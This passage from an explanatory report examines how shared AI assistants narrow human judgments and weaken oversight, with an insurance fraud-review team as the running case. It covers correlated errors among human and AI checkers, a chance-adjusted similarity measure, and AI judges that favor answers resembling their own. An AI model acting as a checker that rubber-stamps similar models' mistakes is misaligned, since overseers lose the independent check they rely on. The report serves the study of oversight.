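Regulators may come to expect such tests. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) anticipates compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works, and warns that the experiments take considerable expertise. A checklist can confirm that adjusters have a button to override the assistant, but it can't show whether they would use it when they should.

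### Three checkers who share a verdict

Most serious decisions pass through several people, and testing each person alone can overlook the biggest problem, which is that they may all miss the same errors. Suppose three fraud readers each catch 70% of errors. If they work independently, all three miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of errors. Now suppose they all give the same verdict in half of all cases, perhaps because they adopt the assistant's, and each still catches 70% of errors in those cases. All three then miss 30% of the errors in that half and 2.7% in the other half, or 16.4% overall.

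In general, if $n$ checkers each catch a share $q$ of errors and have one verdict between them in a share $s$ of cases, the share that all of them miss is

$$s(1-q)+(1-s)(1-q)^n$$

Each reader still catches 70% of errors, so testing readers individually would show no change even though six times as many errors get past everyone. Adding readers barely helps, since even ten would together miss 15% of errors. To bring the share missed by all three readers back down to 2.7%, each would have to catch almost 95%. An assistant that improved people's accuracy that much would make up for the loss of independence.

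The company should therefore show all three readers the same planted errors and count how often none of them objects. A small number of files is enough to reveal whether the readers tend to miss the same errors. Out of 40 errors, on average about one would get past three independent readers, compared with six or seven for readers who share half of their verdicts.

### When the checker is also an AI

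It is tempting to have a second model check the assistant, because a model doesn't get bored. But it may make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of this called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It compares how often two models agree on multiple-choice questions with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

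$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the models choose the same option, averaged over the questions in the set $D$. If model 1 gives option $o$ a probability of $p_1(o)$ and model 2 gives it $p_2(o)$, then

$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o}p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

For the expected agreement, let $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. CAPA assumes that independent models would divide the rest evenly among the wrong options. If every question has $m$ options,

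$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2+\frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{m-1}$$

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right and put all their probability on one answer:

| Their mistakes | Agreement | CAPA | Questions on which both give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 65% | 0 | About 1 |
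| On the same 20 questions, but with different answers | 80% | 0.42 | 0 |
| On 10 shared questions with the same answer, and on 10 others each | 80% | 0.42 | 10 |
| On the same 20 questions with the same answers | 100% | 1 | 20 |

The middle two pairs have the same CAPA, but disagreement would expose all of the mistakes in one pair and only half in the other. An insurer choosing a checker should also look at the last column.

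Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether AI judges favor models similar to themselves. They had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions, and nine judges mark the answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to more similar models, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that reflects accuracy, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers adjusted for it. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). This may not be favoritism in the ordinary sense, because a judge without a key will tend to accept wrong answers it would have given itself.

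They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones had higher CAPA scores with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Both findings are correlations from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old.

Research from 2026 mostly supports the first finding. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites a study by Kuai and colleagues, in which judges whose behavior was more closely tied to that of the model they judged endorsed its answers too readily. It also cites Pombal and colleagues, who found that judges preferred their own answers even with objective scoring rules, and that using several judges reduced this bias but didn't remove it. Support for the second finding still comes mainly from 2025, including the comparison in which more accurate models more often chose the same wrong option.

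Newer studies give less support for the obvious remedy, using a checker from another developer. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open models by training simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Choosing the second model from a different family reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Shared misses also depend on each model's error rate, so a checker from a different family may not help if it is less accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

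In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) had more success by choosing models whose answers had different underlying patterns. They measured the difference by how poorly one model's text helps a program compress another's. Groups of five chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. Unlike CAPA, Tieman and Markou estimated chance agreement from other models' actual mistakes, because nearly every model tends to choose certain wrong options. This tests more fairly whether two particular models are unusually alike, but an insurer also has to worry about the mistakes that nearly all models share, since no checker catches them.

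The similarity between pairs of panel members also understates how often the whole panel is wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions, far more than their average pairwise correlation would predict. In Kohli's test of nine judges, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges erred independently.

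Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. An evaluator asks both models whether a builder's estimate is above the usual price, and separately whether it is at or below that price. If both models say yes to both questions, they share a mistake. The check misses cases where the models give consistent but wrong answers. In their tests, it exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers.

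### People who screen with recommendations

The most relevant experiment on real work took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 people screen 48 real submissions on health, for a total of 3,002 decisions. Depending on the condition, the screeners saw no recommendation, a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the submission, or a recommendation with a written explanation. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports how often their decisions matched GPT-4's:

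| GPT-4's recommendation | Not shown | Shown alone | Shown with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| Reject on subjective grounds, such as quality | 24% | 44% | 56% |

People agreed with GPT-4 more than half of the time without seeing its advice, so only about 20 percentage points of the later agreement came from the advice. Explanations made a clear difference only for rejections on subjective grounds, where screeners had the least to check. Experts and non-experts responded similarly to rejections.

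In the 2025 conference version, both groups that received recommendations made better screening decisions, and explanations brought no further gain. In the newest version, recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with explanations did not (Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). The explanations suppressed "productive overrides", in which people rightly reject bad advice. Screeners with explanations turned down more submissions that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

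The setting may exaggerate the problem. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each submission, which left little time for checking. The researchers had also set GPT-4 to be strict, so it passed 42% of submissions, while people on their own passed 68%. And they judged mistakes by the opinion of other experts, who could be wrong about an unusual idea.

The published agreement rates are split by what GPT-4 recommended, so they don't show how often people overrode right and wrong advice. Other experiments report this. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer and then saw the AI's suggestion with a written explanation. When the two differed, people who had used AI before kept their own answer 49% of the time if the AI was right and 63% if it was wrong. So they could tell good advice from bad, but not well. People who hadn't used AI before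 kept their own answer only 27% of the time when the AI was wrong.

Training in the subject seems to help people catch the assistant's mistakes. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians caught more of its errors. DHInsights reports that written explanations raised lay people's accuracy on skin conditions by 13.4% when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points from the same baseline, explanations improve overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than 61% of the time. Above that rate, a company that tracked only overall accuracy would see an improvement and miss that its staff had become worse at catching mistakes.

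People don't always defer, however. In the tests of the hybrid confirmation tree, they usually kept their own answers. Explanations don't always increase deference either. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations quoting the relevant evidence did not make fact-checkers rely more on wrong advice. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment on loans in which showing evaluators the factors behind the algorithm's recommendation hardly changed how often they disagreed with it, but made their overrides more effective. The evaluators could see when those factors contradicted one another.

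People may override an AI more often without doing so more accurately. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanation highlighted gender, but those overrides were no more accurate than the others. In another experiment, people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors after reading its explanation and 37.5% after seeing only its estimated chance of being right. But SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) notes that the researchers' revised analysis found no significant difference among the four kinds of support they tested (p = 0.055).

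### Whether narrowing itself weakens oversight

No published study appears to have measured both narrowing and error detection in one working organization. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on oversight as either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. The claim that narrowing weakens oversight therefore combines results from separate experiments. Some show that people who share an assistant become more alike, and others show that people often accept an assistant's mistakes. It is reasonable to expect both effects in the same office, but nobody has shown that the teams with the narrowest range of judgments miss the most errors.

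The MIT Solve figures suggest that the link could be weak. Among submissions that GPT-4 rejected on subjective grounds, people passed about 76% without its advice and 44% when they saw its advice with an explanation. If every submission in that group had the same chance of passing, two screeners would have given the same verdict 64% of the time without the advice and only 51% with it. People followed GPT-4 more but agreed with one another less, because the advice moved some of them away from the majority view. If everyone had followed GPT-4, they would all have agreed. A company that measured only the spread of verdicts could therefore see more disagreement while its staff were becoming easier to mislead.

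To test the link, the insurer could compare how much each team's spread has fallen since the baseline audit with the share of planted errors that all its readers miss. With only eight teams, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that narrowing caused the missed errors, since a team with too many claims might both copy the assistant and stop checking. Good training, by contrast, could bring people's figures closer together while helping them catch more errors.

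A more direct test would vary how many readers see the same faulty summary. On a random half of the test claims, all three fraud readers would get the summary. On the rest, one reader would get it and the other two would work from the original documents. The company could then estimate how much protection it loses when everyone starts from the same text by comparing how often errors get past all three readers in each group.

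## Ways of using assistants that keep judgments varied

An insurer may find that its three fraud readers now report the same problems in every file, and that planted errors often get past all of them. It can keep the assistant, which may also have made each reader more accurate, and change what it rewards, which assistants the readers use, who the readers are, or when they consult the assistant. These changes suit tasks like checking for fraud, but in valuing roofs they could simply bring back unwanted variation.

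### Rewarding original work

Employees have little reason to keep their work varied for the company's sake. A reader who starts from the assistant's summary finishes sooner, while the company bears the cost of losing a separate opinion. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe a similar conflict with a mathematical model of writing style. Suppose that all writers put a weight of $b$ on sounding like the AI model, $c$ on keeping their own style, and $\theta$ on standing out from one another. If $b$ is more than twice $\theta$, writers who consider only themselves move toward the model's style by a fraction

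$$\frac{b-\theta}{b-\theta+c}$$

of the distance. The best fraction for the group is smaller, because a writer who keeps a distinct style also helps the others stand out:

$$\frac{b-2\theta}{b-2\theta+c}$$

With $b=3$ and $c=\theta=1$, writers move two thirds of the way when half would be best. A bonus that doubled the personal value of standing out would reduce the move to half.

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested such a bonus in two preregistered trials, one with 200 people writing short stories and the other with 400 people writing sales pitches for a digital camera. They randomly assigned participants to write alone or with GPT-5-mini, and promised a bonus for either originality or technical quality.

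Among AI users who wrote pitches, the originality bonus significantly increased variety on six of seven embedding measures. Among those who wrote stories, variety was also higher with the bonus on most measures, but the differences were not significant. The bonus did not make AI users' texts as varied as those of people writing alone. Across both trials, AI users' texts were significantly more alike than unaided texts in 19 of 28 comparisons between groups offered the same type of bonus.

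People with the originality bonus kept using the AI but copied less from it. In a typical pitch, 67% of the wording came from the AI, compared with 87% under the quality bonus. Another language model scored their pitches somewhat lower on technical quality. But among pitches with the same quality score, theirs were still more varied, so weaker writing doesn't explain the whole gain in variety.

Competition may have contributed to the effect, because only the most original quarter of participants could expect the originality bonus, while everyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus. In an exploratory analysis, people with more AI experience copied more and produced more similar work, so narrowing may not fade as an insurer's staff get used to the assistant.

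A fraud department can't reward originality alone, because readers would have a reason to report far-fetched suspicions about honest customers. It could instead pay for each confirmed problem that no other reader reported. The department would then have to investigate more reports, and readers might become less willing to share what they know.

### Giving people different assistants

If everyone gets suggestions from the same assistant with the same instructions, the company could vary the instructions. Each reader's assistant could take a different role, called a *persona*, such as a roofer, an accountant or a fraud investigator.

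Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, tried this with a version of Doshi and Hauser's story experiment. They had GPT-4o write 30 plots as each of ten personas, such as a comedy lover from the Caribbean. On a scale where 100 means identical, plots from different personas had an average similarity of 82.9, compared with 91.0 for plots from the original experiment's prompt. Part of this gap may come from the procedure, because GPT-4o wrote each persona's plots in one list, while the plots from the original prompt came from 30 separate runs of an older model.

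People then wrote stories without AI, with access to one randomly chosen plot, or with access to up to five. In the 97 stories analyzed, average similarity to the centroid was 90.6 without AI, 90.1 with one plot and 90.2 with up to five. None of the differences was significant.

This null result is weak evidence that personas prevent narrowing. With about 32 people per group, the study would more often than not have missed the effect even if personas made no difference and one plot narrowed the stories as much as in the original experiment. The estimates pointed toward slightly more variety, and the 95% confidence interval for one plot rules out narrowing as large as the original's, but not narrowing about half that size. The experiment also had no group that received plots from an ordinary prompt, so it can't show how its participants would have written with them. Wan and Kalman estimate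 that they would have needed about 165 participants for an 80% chance of detecting differences as large as those they observed.

Another approach gives each person two assistants with different jobs. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, had people write an argumentative essay and a creative one. Some worked alone, some had either Claude or ChatGPT, and some had both. In the pairs, one assistant might suggest counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence. The researchers extracted the main points of each essay and measured how similar they were across the 247 people who submitted two usable essays:

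| Help | Average similarity of main points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.735 |
| One assistant | 0.748 |
| Two assistants with different roles | 0.737 |

The increase with one assistant was significant (p = 0.033), but the difference between one assistant and two was not quite significant (p = 0.065). The two assistants differed in both role and model, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Essay quality improved with one assistant or two, with no significant difference between them. But people with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused, and found the help less useful.

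This comparison may understate the benefit of adding a second assistant for an insurer that uses only one. Half of the people with one assistant had Claude and the other half had ChatGPT, so the group already had some variety in its sources. But if every fraud reader consults the same two assistants, they all see the same two opinions. Giving each reader a different assistant avoids this but can make the service uneven if one assistant is worse than the others.

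Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, combined the two approaches by using five models and many personas. They collected 2,200 hypotheses about puzzling events and 2,200 short stories under eleven arrangements of people and AI. In most arrangements, the mixture of models and personas preserved more variety than a single model did. The researchers didn't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas. Because different models often give similar answers, varying the personas may do more to preserve variety than adding models from other suppliers.

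### Assistants that adapt to each person

An assistant can also learn from its user's own work. In the model by Thejaswi and colleagues, each writer has a preferred style, and the text they eventually produce mixes it with the assistant's style, which has weight $\lambda$. With a shared assistant, the differences between writers shrink to $1-\lambda$ of their original size. Retraining it on everyone's texts changes the common style but leaves these differences just as small.

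Now suppose that each writer has a separate assistant, and that a share $s$ of the text used to update it comes from that writer, while the rest comes from everybody. The differences between writers shrink to

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-s\lambda}$$

of their original size. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, a shared assistant preserves 20% of the differences. A personal assistant preserves 33% if half of its updates come from its user, 71% if nine tenths do, and 100% if all do. Mild personalization therefore achieves little when people rely heavily on the assistant. In simulations with 100 writers, diversity rose from about 0.057 to 0.171 as $s$ went from 0 to 1.

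The model describes style, not ideas or decisions, and Thejaswi and colleagues have no data from people using such assistants. Personalized advice helped the groups that Fügener and colleagues simulated, but an assistant that learns from a fraud reader may also learn to overlook what the reader overlooks. If the reader never checks invoice dates, for example, the assistant would rarely mention them. This is tolerable if a colleague checks the dates, but not if the reader works alone.

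### Employing people with different backgrounds

A team of former builders, accountants and police officers should notice different things in a claim, but this benefit could disappear if they all take their ideas from one assistant. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested whether this happens among people with different language backgrounds. They had 318 native and 326 non-native English speakers write metaphors for experiences such as watching a terrible film.

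One group worked without AI. Another saw five suggested metaphors from GPT-4o before writing, and a third wrote their own metaphors and then saw suggested explanations of them. The researchers measured the similarity of each metaphor to the centroid of the others, so lower figures mean more variety:

| When the AI helped | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.421 | 0.398 |
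| Before people had an idea | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| After people had an idea | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Non-native speakers' metaphors were significantly more varied than native speakers' when the AI gave no help or helped only after people had come up with their own ideas. When the AI supplied the ideas, metaphors became less varied in both groups, and the difference between the groups was no longer detectable. However, a direct test found no significant change in the gap (p = 0.284), so these results don't prove that AI ideas removed the non-native speakers' advantage.

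Non-native speakers in the AI groups could also work in their own language and have the result translated. The 37% who did so produced the most varied metaphors, but they chose to, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. Letting staff work in their own language would be easy to try.

A company may get less variety from simulating different people than from employing a varied staff. Dong and Yakura built a persona from each participant's age, education, native language and other details, and had three models write metaphors as these people. Every simulated group wrote less varied metaphors than the real participants, including those who had received AI ideas. The metaphors from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were the most varied of the three models', with about 75% of the diversity of people without AI. Simulated people may still be useful as a source of suggestions, as in Wan and Kalman's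 experiment.

Recruiting a varied team takes longer than changing a prompt, and the experiment doesn't show how much a company would gain from doing so. Having a different native language isn't the same as having experience with roofs. Metaphors also have no right answer, but in fraud detection a new colleague's different opinions help only if some of them are correct.

### Asking for people's own judgment first

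The experiment with metaphors also directly tested the order of work. The AI narrowed people's ideas when they used it first but had no detectable effect on them when they used it afterward. *Timing Matters* (2025) attributes this to *fixation*, in which an early suggestion sets a line of thought and people stop exploring others. It recommends giving people access to the AI only after they have thought of ideas on their own, and offering fragments rather than complete solutions in the early stages.

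Forming an idea before using AI doesn't keep people's wording varied. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in their measure, the responses of people who got AI help after forming their own idea were significantly more alike than those of people without AI. Jo and Raghavan's story writers also planned for up to five minutes before they could use AI, and their finished stories still became more alike. Most of these writers had asked the AI for a complete draft.

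Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, compared more stages of the work. Each story went through a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, did every job except one, which the researchers gave to people. Diversity here is 1 minus the average similarity between stories from the same prompt:

| The job people did | Diversity of the final stories |
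|---|---|
| Reviewing | 0.214 |
| Writing the draft | 0.278 |
| Planning | 0.358 |
| Revising | 0.401 |

(The paper prints the last figure under "Human Review", evidently by mistake.) For comparison, the average was 0.19 when AI did everything and 0.53 when people did. Planning increased variety while keeping creativity ratings close to those of AI stories. Revising increased variety at least as much, but those stories had the lowest average rating of the four. Reviewing made no detectable difference, perhaps because the AI often ignored the comments. A company therefore shouldn't expect staff comments on AI drafts to add much variety.

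Nguyen and colleagues' results complicate the advice to let people go first. With a single model, variety was greater when AI supplied the ideas and people wrote the text than when the roles were reversed. In a separate test, people could decline the help. Of those offered AI ideas, 67% accepted, and the hypotheses of the whole group, including those who declined, were 5% more varied than those of people without AI. Of those offered an AI draft to edit, 53% accepted, and the whole group's hypotheses were 6% less varied than those of people without AI.

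The results may disagree because the suggestions took different forms. Dong and Yakura's participants could submit a suggested metaphor unchanged, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' participants had to turn ideas into a text. The measures also differ, since Dong and Yakura's main measure excluded text the AI had helped with. The safest arrangement is probably for fraud readers to list the problems they see, consult the assistant, and then write the final report themselves. This takes more time, particularly on files with nothing wrong.

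These experiments measured ideas and texts, not amounts of money. For amounts, asking people for their own figures first isn't enough to keep the final figures varied. The five adjusters who valued the flooded kitchen did this, and their final figures still converged. The company benefits from the unaided figures only if it uses them, for example by averaging them or by following a procedure like the hybrid confirmation tree.

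### Checking that a remedy works

The company should choose its measure before the trial, because the choice can change the conclusion. In Jo and Raghavan's stories, most of the narrowing in wording had disappeared by the final version, but the narrowing on embedding measures remained. Wan and Kalman found significantly more variety with one plot when they analyzed pairs of stories (p = 0.019), but no significant difference between the groups when they used one average per story (p = 0.103). In Dong and Yakura's experiment, help with explanations looks harmless or harmful depending on whether the measure includes the explanations. For fraud readers, the main measure could be the number of different confirmed problems that three readers find in the same file.

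In the trial, some teams should keep the ordinary assistant while others get the new arrangement, because a comparison with unaided staff alone can't show whether the new arrangement improves on current practice. The company should include test files with known answers and record how often each reader is right, how often all three miss a planted error, and how long the work takes. It can compare variety among reports of equal quality, as Jo and Raghavan did. But it should also report the overall change in quality, because the good reports could be varied even if the new arrangement made most reports worse.

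Some variety is only random. A language model's *temperature* setting controls how much chance affects its choice of words. When Dong and Yakura raised GPT-4o mini's temperature to the maximum, the metaphors became more varied, but one word in seven was gibberish. Randomness can also add useless variety to numerical estimates. If the repair of the flooded kitchen costs 100, the average of the five assisted figures has a squared error of 100. Adding a random amount with a standard deviation of 17 to each figure would restore most of the original spread but raise the expected squared error of the average to about 158.

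Calibration cases can help detect random variety. If one fraud reader regularly finds invoice problems and another regularly finds problems with photographs, those differences should reappear when they judge similar files again, while differences due to chance won't. Readers can also make the same mistakes consistently, so this check doesn't replace comparing their judgments with known answers.

Measured diversity can also rise without judgments becoming more varied. When AI revised its own stories in the experiment by Li and colleagues, their measured diversity rose slightly, although the revisions mostly reworded or elaborated the existing plots. Fraud reports could likewise score as more diverse on an embedding measure because each reader's assistant had a different writing style. The company can check for this by reducing each report to a list of problems, as Gusev did with peer reviews,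 and counting the distinct problems. The assistants' new personas haven't worked if the reports sound different but the readers still find only the wrong invoice date.
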